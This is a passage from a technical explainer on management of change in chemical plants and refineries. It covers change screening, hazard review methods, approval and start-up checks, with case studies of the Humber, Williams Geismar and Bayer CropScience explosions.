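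Nobody had inspected the elbow in its twenty years of service when it burst at about 2.20 pm on 16 April. The gas cloud, roughly 175 metres by 80, ignited 20 to 30 seconds later. Fire then broke open other pipes, and the site lost about 180 tonnes of flammable liquid and gas in all. Because of the holiday, only 185 people were on site, compared with about 800 on a normal weekday, and most were indoors getting ready for a shift change. Nobody died or was seriously injured. The blast wrecked the unit, severely damaged an empty contractors' canteen and led to about 370 reports of damage outside the site. The refinery shut down for several weeks.

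HSE concluded that an MOC review of the injection point could have identified the corrosion risk. It thought that an inspection programme following good industry practice would very probably have prevented the accident. The screening failures therefore only partly explain the explosion, though they created the hazard and then made it harder for inspectors to find.

ConocoPhillips pleaded guilty to health and safety offences in December 2004. The following June the court fined it £895,000 and ordered it to pay £218,854 in costs. The explosion accounted for £800,000 of the fine. The rest was for overdue inspections of pressure equipment and, according to Wired-Gov's *ConocoPhillips Ltd Fined £895,000 After Explosion at Refinery* (2005), for a gas leak at a nearby site five months after the explosion. The charges over the explosion covered the period from January 1996, long after the refinery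 installed the injection point.

### Designing the screen

A firm has to decide who does the screening. At Humber, the production staff knew when the water was running but saw the clogging as a processing problem, and the corrosion specialists did not know how the refinery was using the water. A firm can let anyone raise a possible change and have a specialist decide whether it counts as one. ABS Group's *Change Identification Issue*, a guide to this type of failure, recommends giving staff the power to start an assessment and specific examples of what does and does not need review. Olsen would let the project leader screen for the obvious disciplines, such as electrical work, but wants a skilled process safety practitioner to sign off on the process safety screening.

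Some engineers hesitate to bother a specialist with a simple question. Olsen replies that a simple question should not take long to answer. She describes a plant engineer who was planning a temporary pipe repair with a proprietary connector. The engineer held a mechanical engineering licence but still sent the design to the company's mechanical group, which knew of recent findings about how long the connector could safely stay in service.

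AXA XL points out the paradox that someone has to review an item to establish that it needs no review. It suggests keeping a list of past decisions so that staff can approve an identical case without further work. This should suit routine pump and filter replacements. But an entry that read only "pressure transmitter, same range" would have allowed staff to approve the transmitters that leaked, so each entry needs to include the properties that justified the decision.

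How much to leave to judgment is less clear. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* suggests that plants with a sound safety culture can rely on trained employees' judgment, while those whose culture is uncertain need more prescriptive procedures. But a plant may misjudge its own culture, and outsiders may do no better. In 1996 HSE auditors concluded that the Humber refinery had a "well-developed safety management system". HSE later found that, for some of the next five years, the company was failing to meet its own standards.

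A procedure can also either give every change the same review or sort changes into tiers that get different reviews. Olsen argues that small changes need the same basic process as large ones, but fewer reviewers. Her example form lists more than twenty kinds of review, from pumps to metallurgy, and a small change would need only a few. The federal rule creates a tier through its pre-startup safety review, which OSHA said it had not meant to require for every slight modification. California's refinery rule has a separate category for major changes, and in the UK offshore regime a revision needs the regulator's acceptance only if it is material.

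Sorting changes into tiers saves effort, but someone has to judge how serious a change is before anyone has studied it. Someone who sorted changes by size or cost would probably have put the injection point at Humber, a small water connection to an existing vent, in the lowest tier.

Firms also need a rule for doubtful cases. Buyson and Green recommend treating them as changes, but this may overload the system. AXA XL warns that an MOC system with no way to screen out routine work would soon break down completely. Each review can create a lot of work, since changing a single valve can affect 11 elements of process safety management, according to the inspection guide *interrelationship elements*. Once a backlog builds up, reviewers may start signing forms without reading them, and staff have a reason to describe their work as replacement in kind.

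By a rough calculation, review is still worthwhile. After the explosion, ConocoPhillips spent £10.16 million on the first stage of a programme to inspect Humber's pipes. If a short review costs £500 in staff time, it would pay for itself if it had a one in 20,000 chance of preventing that expense alone. But this assumes that reviewers give each case proper attention, which they will not do if they are swamped. The best remedy for a backlog is therefore probably to review easy cases more quickly rather than to narrow the definition of change.

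A change that someone has wrongly screened out is much harder for managers to find than a backlog, because it may leave no MOC record. In its 2006 letter, OSHA said that a firm need not keep a file to prove that something was a replacement in kind, although it must keep information about the new part. OSHA also expects firms to audit a representative number of their completed MOC reviews, but this sample will miss changes that were never reviewed. Buyson and Green, as well as Lape, advise writing down the reason for each replacement-in-kind decision so that auditors can check it. Auditors can also search maintenance orders and purchase records for changes that have no MOC form. When an internal audit finds that a plant has been running with an unreviewed change, EPA recommends completing the paperwork late and labelling it "for recordkeeping purposes", according to Buyson and Green.

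## Reviewing the hazards of a proposed change

Once a firm decides that a proposal counts as a change, it has to work out how the change could cause an accident. The federal rule doesn't specify a method, so practice varies. Some firms do a full process hazard analysis when the change is major, extensive or high-risk, according to *Key Questions and Answers in Process Safety*, a guide by the consultancy Primatech.

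The proposer usually starts a review by describing the change and marking it on copies of the plant's drawings. Reviewers then look for equipment failures and human errors that could start an accident, called initiating events, and trace what would follow from each one. They list the existing safeguards, decide whether these are good enough, and write an action item if they are not.

### Four methods of review

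A checklist is a list of questions that reviewers answer with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "needs more information". DOE (2004), a US Department of Energy handbook for its contractors, recommends that people with long experience of the process write the list. Less experienced engineers can then apply it.

Checklists are good for catching familiar hazards and departures from engineering codes. The sample printed with Hansen and Gammel's article includes the entries "Stress" and "Pipe/equipment supports". Either might have stopped the Flixborough bypass if the person filling in the form had known how to calculate the stress. But a checklist covers only what its writers thought of, and it can identify a hazard without showing how an accident would unfold. OSHA warns in its compliance guidelines that checklists work well for a stable process but may miss the most recent changes.

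In a what-if analysis, a group of experienced people think up questions and answer them. If a supervisor wants to run a reactor ten degrees hotter, someone might ask, "What if the cooling water fails at the new temperature?" or "What if the night shift still has the old instructions?" Two or three people may be enough for a simple process. The group can spot unusual combinations of events that no checklist author foresaw, but the method does not ensure that they cover everything. DOE considers it powerful when the team is experienced and well organised, and likely to give incomplete results otherwise.

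Reviewers can combine what-if analysis with a checklist by brainstorming first and then using the checklist to find gaps. DOE gives an example of a system that supplies hydrogen fluoride, a toxic and corrosive gas, to a reactor. The brainstorm produced eight what-if questions. The checklist then added two possibly fatal scenarios: a relief valve that fails to open, and an operator who removes an empty cylinder without first closing its valve. For a small system, DOE estimates that the evaluation takes 4 to 8 hours by either method alone and 6 to 12 hours by the combination, plus time for preparation and writing up. Its estimates for a large process are 3 to 5 days by either method alone and 4 to 7 days by the combination.

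A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more systematic. The leader divides the plant into sections called nodes, such as a single vessel or pipe. For each node, the team states what should happen there and combines a fixed set of guide words with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. "More" plus "pressure", for example, gives the deviation "high pressure". For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The table applies the guide words to a heated vessel that has just had a block valve, which staff open or close to start or stop the flow, fitted in its outlet pipe.

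| Guide word | Meaning | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | The intended thing does not happen | No flow out of the vessel, because someone has closed the valve |
| More | Too much of something | High pressure, because heat is still entering |
| Less | Too little of something | Low flow, because the valve is only partly open |
| Part of | Something is missing from the mixture | The feed lacks one of its components |
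| As well as | Something extra is present | Water remains in the vessel after cleaning |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid flows back into the vessel through the outlet |
| Other than | Something else happens entirely | The vessel is on standby, not in normal operation |

A HAZOP can find deviations that nobody would have thought to ask about, but it takes a lot of time. For process hazard analyses in general, DOE estimates 8 to 12 hours of preparation for each piping and instrumentation diagram, and another 8 hours to write up the results. It also finds that teams become less efficient if they meet for more than three six-hour sessions a week. A study with very large nodes can miss deviations, while one with very small nodes becomes tedious and can separate a cause from its consequences.

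HAZOP teams can also focus too much on normal operation. Process Improvement Institute's *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2026) describes non-routine operation as a weak point of hazard analyses, along with damage mechanisms such as corrosion. The institute says OSHA always intended analyses to cover every mode of operation but only recently stepped up enforcement on non-routine ones. The HAZOP guide word "other than" should prompt the team to consider start-up, maintenance and standby.

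These methods find possible accidents but do not calculate how often they would happen. Layer of protection analysis makes a rough estimate for one scenario at a time. The analyst takes the yearly frequency of the initiating event, f₀, and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

The analyst then compares the result with the firm's target. A safeguard counts only if it could stop the accident by itself and does not depend on the initiating event or on another safeguard in the calculation. For example, an alarm and an automatic shutdown that share one sensor count as a single safeguard. One analyst can do the arithmetic, but needs a scenario from one of the other methods and reasonable failure figures. The analysis is good at showing how much a change weakens a safeguard that still appears on the drawings. It misses any scenario that nobody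 has identified, and it underestimates the frequency if two safeguards share a hidden cause of failure.

Hansen and Gammel say that a major modification needs a formal hazard analysis, such as a HAZOP or a fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They add that many MOC procedures are unclear about when to do one, so people tend to skip it to save time and money. A firm could prevent this by listing triggers in its procedure, such as any change to a relief path, an automatic shutdown or the chemistry of a reaction. Cost would be a poor trigger, as the water injection point at Humber showed.

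### Who should do the review

Under OSHA's guidelines, a process hazard analysis team can have as few as two people, but it should have an impartial leader and know the operating practices, "including how the work is actually performed", which may differ from the written procedure.

The other members of the review team depend on the change. Richard Mundy, a chemical engineer who wrote about MOC for the fiftieth anniversary of Flixborough, doubts that just any review would have caught the danger of spraying treated cooling water on the fifth reactor. The team might have needed both a chemist who understood the water and an engineer who understood corrosion.

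The proposer should attend the review because they know the most about the change. But a proposer who reviews the change alone is likely to repeat any wrong assumption in the original design. Proposers have usually settled on a solution and want to see it built, so they tend to check that the new equipment will work and think less about how it will affect everything connected to it. Mundy recommends a team with "enough independence" from the proposer. He also says that firms often choose an option before properly studying the problem and the alternatives, one of which may be safer. An independent reviewer can more easily suggest starting again.

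Reviewers can meet, or they can pass the form from one person to the next. The procedure in Hansen and Gammel's article uses a meeting. The proposer sends everyone the drawings and documents, and the group works through the checklist, giving each action an owner and a target date. In a meeting, an operator's remark can prompt a question from an engineer, which is much less likely if each signs the form alone. But a meeting takes more staff time, and Mundy warns that people may try to bypass an inefficient process. For a small change, a conversation between the proposer and the right specialist may be enough.

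### A worked example: a block valve in a relief path

In a hypothetical example, an engineer proposes to fit a block valve between a vessel and its relief valve, which opens automatically when the pressure gets too high. The block valve would let staff isolate the vessel for cleaning while the rest of the plant keeps running.

Suppose that something starts to push the pressure too high once every ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. Operators fail to respond in time on 1 occasion in 10, and the relief valve fails to open on 1 in 100. Without the block valve, the frequency of dangerous overpressure is:

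0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years

The firm's target is also 0.0001 a year, so the original design just meets it.

Now suppose that the block valve is wrongly closed 10% of the time. Relief fails if the block valve is closed, or if it is open but the relief valve does not work:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.109

The new frequency is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.109 = 0.00109 a year, or about once in 920 years

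That is about eleven times the target, even though the relief valve is as reliable as before. With a better relief valve that failed only 1 time in 1,000, relief would still fail 10.09% of the time, because almost all of the risk now comes from the block valve.

The firm could do without the block valve, lock it open, or add a second relief valve directly on the vessel with no valve between them. To compare these options, the analyst needs the lock's probability of failure. A common type of lock is a car seal, a device that holds a valve open or closed so that nobody can move it without authorization. *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board, cites generic industry failure probabilities of 0.1 for a car seal and 0.01 for a relief valve.

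| Option | Probability that relief fails | Overpressure events a year | Compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the block valve | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Equal |
| Keep it, with no lock | 0.109 | 0.00109 | About 11 times higher |
| Lock it open | 0.0199 | 0.0002 | About twice as high |
| Add a second relief valve | 0.00109 | 0.000011 | About 9 times lower |

The figure for locking the valve open assumes that the seal prevents nine out of ten wrongful closures, so the valve is closed 1% of the time instead of 10%. This is optimistic if the seal and the valve can fail for the same reason. Someone who believes the valve should be closed may cut the seal or never fit it, and then the probability goes back to 0.109. Staff also have to unlock the valve each time they clean the vessel and remember to lock it open again.

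The figure for the second relief valve assumes that the two relief paths fail independently, which may not be true if the same deposits can clog both. However, even if the analyst ignores the old path, the new valve alone brings the frequency back to 0.0001. If the plant can tolerate shutting down for cleaning, removing the block valve is simplest. Otherwise a second relief valve is best, since it is the only one of these options that keeps the block valve and meets the target.

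The calculation covers only accidents that were possible before the change. A new block valve can make another accident possible, in which staff heat a vessel full of liquid while it is isolated.

### The Williams Geismar explosion

The CSB report describes a Williams plant at Geismar, Louisiana, that made ethylene and propylene. One distillation column separated propylene from propane, using heat from two heat exchangers called reboilers. In each reboiler, hot water flowed through tubes and boiled the liquid propane in the shell around them. In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time and had no valves between them and the column, so the relief valves on top of the column protected the reboilers too.

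The water left tarry deposits in the tubes, and staff had to stop the column to clean them. Williams worked out that the column could run on one reboiler, and in 2000 its managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including the column's two reboilers. Staff could then clean one reboiler while the other was running, and keep the clean one on standby. But closing the valves on the standby reboiler also cut it off from the relief valves.

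Williams fitted the valves during a shutdown from 4 January to 20 February 2001. It carried out a pre-startup safety review on 1 February but did not begin the MOC review until 2 March, when the plant was already running with the new valves. A reviewer who found a serious problem would have had to ask for the plant to be shut down again. Managers approved the change on 6 April. The CSB concluded that Williams had treated the review as a regulatory requirement rather than a tool for finding hazards.

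The review consisted of a checklist for the managers of six departments: operations, maintenance, technical, environmental, safety and project engineering. They got four important answers wrong:

- They indicated that the valves did not need car seals to hold them open. This was the only form of overpressure protection on the checklist, which did not mention fitting a relief valve to each reboiler.
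- They indicated that the existing operating procedures were adequate. Williams had only a general procedure from 1996 for starting up any reboiler on the site, and it assumed that the process fluid was in the tubes. In these two reboilers it was in the shell, so an operator who followed the procedure could have heated a closed shell.
- They indicated that the change did not need a process hazard analysis.
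- They indicated that the new equipment met all codes and standards, or that the question did not apply. In fact, the codes required overpressure protection for the reboilers.

One checklist entry should have led the managers to the hazard, because the only reason to seal these valves open was to keep a path to the relief valves. But a manager could answer that entry without knowing the reason. The CSB thought the reviewers had concentrated on paperwork and maintenance for the new valves rather than on how the valves affected the rest of the process.

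Williams had several more chances to find and fix the problem. Later in 2001, or possibly around the same time as the MOC review, a process hazard analysis team considered what would happen if someone closed the reboiler valves when they should be open. This was the right scenario, but the team predicted only a minor upset. It also noticed that the plant's drawing did not show the valves.

The 2006 team recognised that the reboilers might lack relief protection and recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each. However, the outside contractor who led the study wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time, in which case the valves would have been open anyway. Staff put a car seal only on the running reboiler, without an MOC review, and Williams marked the recommendation complete in January 2010.

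In 2008 an engineer from another contractor checked the plant's relief valves. She reported that unless someone sealed the reboilers' valves open, the reboilers had no protection against liquid expanding as the water heated it. She emailed the two possible remedies to a Williams project engineer. Williams did not create a new action item because it expected the 2006 recommendation to deal with the problem.

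The 2011 team relied on the company's records, which showed that recommendation as complete. Without inspecting the reboilers, the team listed car seals on both as safeguards and rated overpressure as "improbable". It also asked for an update to the drawing. In May 2012 the employee responsible for the drawings noticed that the list of car seals covered only the reboiler in service and added a note to the drawing to match the list. Managers then closed the item.

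By then Reboiler B had been on standby since its maintenance in February 2012. Workers had reportedly left it full of nitrogen, but over the next 16 months liquid propane got in through a leaking valve, a valve opened by mistake or some other route. The reboiler had no instrument to show this.

On 13 June 2013, the flow of hot water through the running reboiler was falling, and an operations supervisor went out to find the cause. At 8.33 am he probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B while its propane valves were still closed, though the CSB could not establish why. Reboiler B exploded about three minutes later.

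Propane expands a great deal when heated. The CSB calculated that the propane mixture weighed 30.89 pounds per cubic foot at 77°F (25°C) but only 20.22 at 187°F (86°C), the temperature of the water. The fraction of the closed space that the cool liquid had to occupy to fill it completely when hot was therefore:

20.22 / 30.89 = 0.655

If the shell and the pipes up to the closed valves were about two-thirds full, the liquid would expand to fill them when heated, and the pressure would then rise very quickly. The reboiler had a maximum allowable pressure of 300 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 21 bar. It burst at between 674 and 1,212 psi. The propane flashed into vapour and ignited in a huge fireball.

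An operator working nearby died at the scene, and the supervisor died of burns the next day. Another 167 people reported injuries, all but three of them contractors. About 800 contractors were at the plant for an expansion project. The plant stayed shut for 18 months. OSHA's fines came to $36,000.

The standby reboiler had much less protection than the vessel in the worked example. Its valves were closed for months by design, blocking the path to pressure relief, so the probability that relief would fail was close to 1, not 0.109. An operator's response also offered little protection, because the person who could respond had probably opened the hot-water valves himself and had no reason to expect a problem. With propane in the shell, the reboiler would burst about as often as somebody opened the hot-water valves before opening the path to relief.

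Williams afterwards fitted a relief valve to the shell of each reboiler. The company also made clear that standby equipment needs relief protection, which some staff may not have realised, and that equipment is out of service only once staff have fully isolated and emptied it. The American Petroleum Institute published a new edition of its standard on relief systems seven months later, and may already have been revising it. The 2007 edition had let firms choose between a relief device and administrative controls such as car seals, with only a vague warning about the controls. The 2014 edition requires a relief device wherever closing an outlet valve could raise the pressure above what the design code allows, but the CSB found another passage that still accepts administrative controls for expanding liquids.

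Williams also changed how it reviews changes. One employee told the CSB that before the accident the form "was passed from desk to desk or mailbox to mailbox". Now representatives of every department meet to discuss the change and can refer it for a full HAZOP. The CSB thought that this could have helped to identify the hazard in 2001. It might have, but a team had also carried out that year's process hazard analysis and made the same mistake. The engineer who was checking relief valves in 2008 gave the clearest warning, so a team reviewing a change to a relief path should probably include a specialist in relief systems, whichever method it uses.

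## Authorizing the change, starting up and closing the record

Even if the reviewers find every hazard, a change can cause an accident if the wrong person approves it or the plant starts up before the work and training are complete.

### Who approves which change

Firms usually send riskier changes to more senior or more independent people. In its *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI Process safety management framework element 12* (2015), the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, allows a competent line manager with delegated authority to approve a low-risk change. A high-risk change first goes to a group of independent people who together know operations, maintenance, process design, training and safety. A line manager then approves or rejects it, and can attend the group's meeting to save a step.

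Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, suggests matching the approver's seniority to the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the planned safeguards are in place. But this figure assumes the safeguards will work. In the earlier block-valve example, the risk came much closer to the target once the analyst counted a lock on the valve. A firm using the lower figure might send the change to a junior manager, who would then have to judge whether staff would keep the lock on. It seems safer to choose the approver by how bad the accident would be if the safeguards failed. The Energy Institute's guidance calls for reviewers to record the risk both with and without the control measures, so the approver should have both figures.

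The approver can be a line manager, who runs the unit, or a technical authority, a senior specialist responsible for standards in a field such as pressure equipment. A line manager knows how the unit runs, controls its staff and budget, and can delay a start-up. But the manager often has a production target, which any delay makes harder to meet. A technical authority has no such target and is more likely to know what the design codes require, but may know less about how the unit runs on a night shift.

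HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* leaves this choice open. It calls only for authorization by "competent personnel of senior status" after a technical investigation. AIChE notes that final approval often comes from someone outside the review team. This stops reviewers from approving their own work, but it does little to reduce production pressure if that person is the unit's manager. For a high-risk change, a firm should probably require approval from both the manager and the specialist, and refer disagreements to someone more senior who is not judged on the unit's output. Otherwise a specialist may raise a concern and then let it drop, as the area engineer at Flixborough did with the pipe support.

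### Signatures and software

A sample form from the State of Ohio has a single signature authorizing start-up, so the approver cannot assume that somebody else has checked. Vickie Chapman's model procedure, which Hansen and Gammel print with their article, calls for at least three people to sign after a final inspection: the person who proposed the change, an operating technician and the department manager. Having several signers brings in more knowledge, but each may rely on the others. Williams Geismar had managers from six departments fill in its checklist and still missed the hazard. A firm can get most of the benefits of both approaches by having each specialist sign for a named subject and one manager sign for the whole decision.

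Sometimes one person signs in several roles, such as proposer, technical reviewer and approver. This is most likely on a small site or when colleagues are on leave. The form then appears to show three separate checks, although only one person has checked the change.

Paper forms suit a site that makes few changes, but they are easy to lose or backdate. An electronic system can have what Mundy calls "gates", which stop a change from moving to the next stage until someone with the right competence has signed. It also keeps the documents together and can email people when an action is waiting for them. But someone has to maintain the system, which may be a full-time job at a large site.

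Electronic time stamps also make it easier to spot approvals dated after the work, like the one at Williams Geismar. But software controls only the record, so a fitter can still install a valve before anyone has approved the change. To prevent that, the firm could require an approved change number before issuing a work permit.

### What has to be ready before start-up

Finishing every action before start-up keeps the plant idle for tasks such as redrawing diagrams, and may delay a change that makes the plant safer. The Energy Institute therefore lets a project team hand over new equipment with an agreed list of outstanding items, which the firm must track to completion. The obvious test for each item is whether anyone needs it to run or maintain the process safely from the first hour. This test divides the actions roughly as follows.

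| Action | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and test the safeguards that the review relied on | Before start-up | The approval assumed that they would work |
| Issue the new procedures and safe operating limits | Before | Operators need them for the start-up itself |
| Train operators, maintenance staff and contractors | Before | They could cause an accident by working as they used to |
| Mark the change on working copies of the drawings | Before | Someone may have to isolate the equipment on the first night |
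| Redraw the master drawings | After, by a fixed date | The marked-up copies will do in the meantime |
| Buy spare parts | Usually after | The new parts should not need replacing at once |
| Check that the change works as intended | After a few months | This takes operating experience |

In the pre-startup safety review, the firm checks that the new equipment matches the design and that procedures and training are in place. This is the last chance to find a mistake while the equipment is still empty. The Energy Institute's list for this review also includes permits, emergency and maintenance procedures, and whether the firm has carried out its risk assessment's recommendations. HSE's guidance lists two separate checks, one that staff have carried out all the intended hardware and software actions and a final one before commissioning. It adds a safety audit after a few months of operation.

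Reviewers can do much of this quickly at a desk with a checklist, but a tick is reliable only if evidence supports it, so they should see the test results and the training register and then walk round the equipment. In Chapman's procedure, the walk comes after the team has finished all its actions, so that the inspectors see the plant as it will be at startup.

Hansen and Gammel say it is not uncommon to find no record of a pre-startup safety review where the law required one. They add that some firms know a new operating procedure does not by itself trigger this review, and wrongly conclude that it doesn't need a management of change review either.

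A memo may be enough to tell people about a relocated valve, while a new control system probably calls for classroom sessions and practice on a simulator. Hansen and Gammel often see firms start up before the training is done, or keep no record of when it happened and who attended. They also cite advice to inform the purchasing department and the stores. Otherwise someone may order the old part again and fit it as a replacement in kind.

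### Closing the record

Most companies attach marked-up copies of drawings and procedures to the MOC form and later use them to correct the master copies. According to Hansen and Gammel, a random field check may show that in many cases nobody made the corrections, which leaves later reviewers with drawings that do not match the plant.

The Energy Institute recommends keeping a register of all changes, with the description, reason, proposer, status and control measures for each. The register includes rejected changes, which makes it harder for someone to resubmit a refused proposal to a different manager as if it were new. Before a project closes, representatives of the project team and of the people who run the equipment confirm that the outstanding items and control measures are complete, and a line manager accepts their assessment.

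Many changes never reach this stage. Hansen and Gammel cite an estimate that a medium-sized plant with poor tracking can easily have more than 1,000 open MOCs, and say that one person may have hundreds of actions from change reviews, hazard analyses and audits. Some of these stay open only because nobody has recorded that the work is done, which makes it harder to identify the dangerous ones.

Mundy suggests that managers track how many permanent changes are still open six months after the work, and the Energy Institute has them count overdue control measures. The second figure is more useful, because one missing safeguard matters more than many diagrams that haven't been updated. But managers can make either figure look better by closing unfinished actions, so someone other than the person responsible should check a sample of closed actions at the equipment.

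### The Bayer CropScience explosion

Bayer CropScience made an insecticide called methomyl at Institute, West Virginia, the site of the 1985 release that led to OSHA's special inspections. On 28 August 2008 a vessel there exploded while staff were restarting the unit after a long shutdown. The following account relies mainly on the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

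Methomyl breaks down when hot, giving off heat and gas, and the reaction speeds up as temperature and concentration rise. Bayer used this reaction to clean waste solvent before burning it as fuel. The waste, which normally contained up to about 22% methomyl, flowed slowly into a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater. Before adding waste, operators were supposed to fill about 30% of the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to 135°C, so that the methomyl would break down soon after it arrived and its concentration would stay below about 0.5%. In a cold vessel, methomyl would accumulate and could later break down all at once.

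Interlocks, automatic controls that block unsafe actions, kept the feed valve shut unless the contents were circulating and hot enough, and the pressure was low enough.

Bayer made two main changes during the shutdown. It replaced the corroded, 25-year-old residue treater with a stainless steel one. This change went through the MOC programme, and the CSB concluded that it did not contribute to the accident. Bayer also installed a new computer control system, which did contribute to the accident.

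Bayer's staff recorded their pre-startup safety reviews on checklists, without directly involving operators or other specialists. On the eight-page checklist for the vessel, they answered "yes" to whether adequate operating procedures existed, but the operators were using an unapproved draft that did not cover the new control system. On the checklist for the control system, they marked equipment checks as complete, although one valve was missing and another was broken. They correctly answered "no" to whether the start-up had adequate technical support, and named two people to deal with the problem. But they set no deadline, and the unit started anyway.

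**Overdue actions.** An internal assessment in autumn 2007 led to an action to revise the unit's procedures, but that action was more than nine months overdue when the explosion happened. In 2006, Bayer had introduced tracking software that automatically notified the people responsible for an action and required a manager's electronic approval to close it. Three weeks before the explosion, 48 "risk sheets", Bayer's term for action items from its hazard analyses, were still open, according to an internal memo.

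Most of the operator training for the methomyl unit was informal and self-paced, because managers assumed that experience with the same control system in the neighbouring Larvin unit would carry over. Bayer had installed the system there in 2007 and had given the Larvin operators four formal sessions and practice on a simulator. But methomyl was harder to control, and some readings now appeared in different units, such as gallons instead of percent full. Operators attached unfinished conversion sheets to the console. One told the CSB that they were "pretty much guessing" when they set the solvent amounts.

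During the restart, the missing and broken valves upset the balance of solvents, and the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. When operators found no crystals, they concluded that the reactor was not making methomyl. Laboratory samples showed concentrations up to eight times the limit, but the staff did not review the results. The waste going to the residue treater contained as much as 40% methomyl.

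The staff also skipped the run with clean solvent that should have filled and heated the vessel. The interlocks should still have kept the feed valve shut, but programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed, and some operators were used to bypassing the temperature interlock. The heater had never reached much above 130°C, so they let the reaction supply the last few degrees. Supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome controls. At about 4 am on 28 August, an operator opened the valve by hand and began feeding waste into a nearly empty, unheated vessel.

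The night shift did not tell the day shift, so nobody took the routine sample from the vessel. When the circulation pump started at 6.14 pm, the contents were at 60 to 65°C. The temperature soon began to climb because methomyl and a related chemical were breaking down. The operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed.

A pressure alarm sounded at about 10.25 pm. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a familiar problem on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to look. The vessel exploded at 10.33 as they approached. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. The relief device was sized for less than 2% methomyl, but the CSB estimated that the vessel contained at least 40%.

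Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours. The 5,700-pound vessel flew into the production unit. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, stood behind a steel blast shield about 70 feet from the vessel's original position, in a different direction. The CSB thought the tank might have leaked if the vessel had hit the top of the shield's frame. The monitors that should have detected such a leak were out of service, and nobody had required them to be working before startup.

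A thorough pre-startup safety review would probably have found the missing valve, the closed steam valve and the outdated procedures. It might not have ended the habit of bypassing interlocks, which Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis had missed. But if the reviewers had tested the interlocks from the console as operators normally left it, they could have discovered that anyone could switch the interlocks off.

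Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast* attributes the early restart to pressure to resume production. Staff told the CSB that managers had set no specific deadline, but everyone knew methomyl stocks were running low, and people wanted to get back to a normal routine. Bayer had replaced the unit's supervisors with self-directed teams, and the team decided to start. The people who want to start a plant therefore need permission from someone outside production, even when managers have set no target.

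Bayer did not rebuild the unit. It agreed to pay $143,000 over OSHA's citations, according to Claims Journal (2010), and later reached a $5.6 million settlement with the federal government. The Department of Justice's *Bayer CropScience to Enhance Safeguards at Chemical Facilities in Four States* shows that $975,000 of the settlement was a penalty and most of the rest was for emergency preparedness and protecting the local river. OSHA had also cited Bayer in 2005, partly for having no system to ensure it resolved the recommendations from its hazard analyses. Bayer certified in writing that it had corrected the problems, and OSHA did not go back to check.

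## Handling temporary, emergency and abnormal changes

The reviews described so far depend on someone planning a change and having time to study it, which often doesn't happen. When a pump fails at night or a storm cuts the power, the people on shift have to act on what they know. Other changes are planned but brief, such as running for a month with an alarm switched off while a spare part is on order. The Flixborough bypass was both hurried and temporary.

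In *Management of change framework with integrated risk analysis for temporary and emergency cases* (2021), Pang names temporary and emergency changes among the main contributors to MOC failures. Pang attributes these failures to lack of time, missing data and inconsistent interpretations of the standards. A temporary change also involves two changes, because someone has to remove it later. By then the engineer who proposed it may have moved to another job, and removing it may require another shutdown.

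People also tend to accept a weaker safeguard if it is only for a few weeks. This can be a bad bargain. Suppose that the pressure in a vessel starts to rise dangerously once every ten years, and an automatic shutdown fails to stop it 1 time in 100. The normal accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. If staff bypass the shutdown for 30 days and put nothing in its place, the probability of an accident in that month is about:

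0.1 × 30/365 = 0.0082

The first month without the safeguard carries as much risk as eight years of normal running. Three 30-day extensions raise the total to 0.033, or 33 years' worth, although the manager who approves each extension sees only one more month. If an operator watches the pressure throughout and catches nine in ten rises, the first month adds less than one year's worth of risk. The substitute for the missing safeguard therefore matters at least as much as the time limit.

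### Expiry dates, extensions and registers

The federal rule requires firms to consider the "necessary time period" for a change but sets no maximum, so firms set their own. The Asia Industrial Gases Association's *Management of Change* (2019), a guide for makers of gases such as oxygen and hydrogen, applies the same procedure to temporary and permanent changes and recommends a maximum duration for temporary ones. When the time runs out, the firm must either return the plant to its original state or make a permanent change.

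Mosaic's *EHSS-Management of Change Program* (2024), a company procedure, requires staff who extend a temporary change past its expiry date to file confirmation in the MOC folder and tell the people affected. This keeps everyone informed, but it is much less work than removing a temporary pipe, so a six-week repair could stay in place for years with its paperwork in order. A firm can make this harder by allowing only one extension and requiring a more senior manager to approve it. Reviewers should also reassess the hazards, since a repair that was safe for six weeks may corrode or work loose in six months. If the change is to become permanent, Mosaic requires a new MOC linked to the old one.

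Some managers would rather have no temporary changes at all. Olsen says in *Temporary Management of Change* (2017) that managers, compliance staff and lawyers fear them, partly because of mistaken readings of the regulations, and that this fear may lead to worse practices. An engineer who cannot get a temporary change approved may instead describe the work as maintenance, and then no one has to check it by a set date.

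Bypassed safeguards need closer watching than most temporary changes, because the plant usually runs just as well without the safeguard. A register in the control room can list each bypass with its reason, its approver, the substitute protection and the date by which the safeguard must be restored. If each shift reads the register at handover, someone may notice that two bypasses, approved separately, have removed both protections against the same accident. But the register only helps if people fill it in, and the Bayer operators who bypassed interlocks might well not have done so. Automatic logging by the control system would be more reliable.

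When the bypass ends, someone needs to test the safeguard, preferably not the person who reconnected it. A shutdown can look intact on the screen while a valve or a line of code still disables it, as with the circulation interlock at Bayer. Staff also have to withdraw the temporary drawings and instructions. OSHA's *Detailed MOC Guidelines* suggests a time limit, such as 90 days, on using marked-up records before the plant formally updates them.

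### The emergency route

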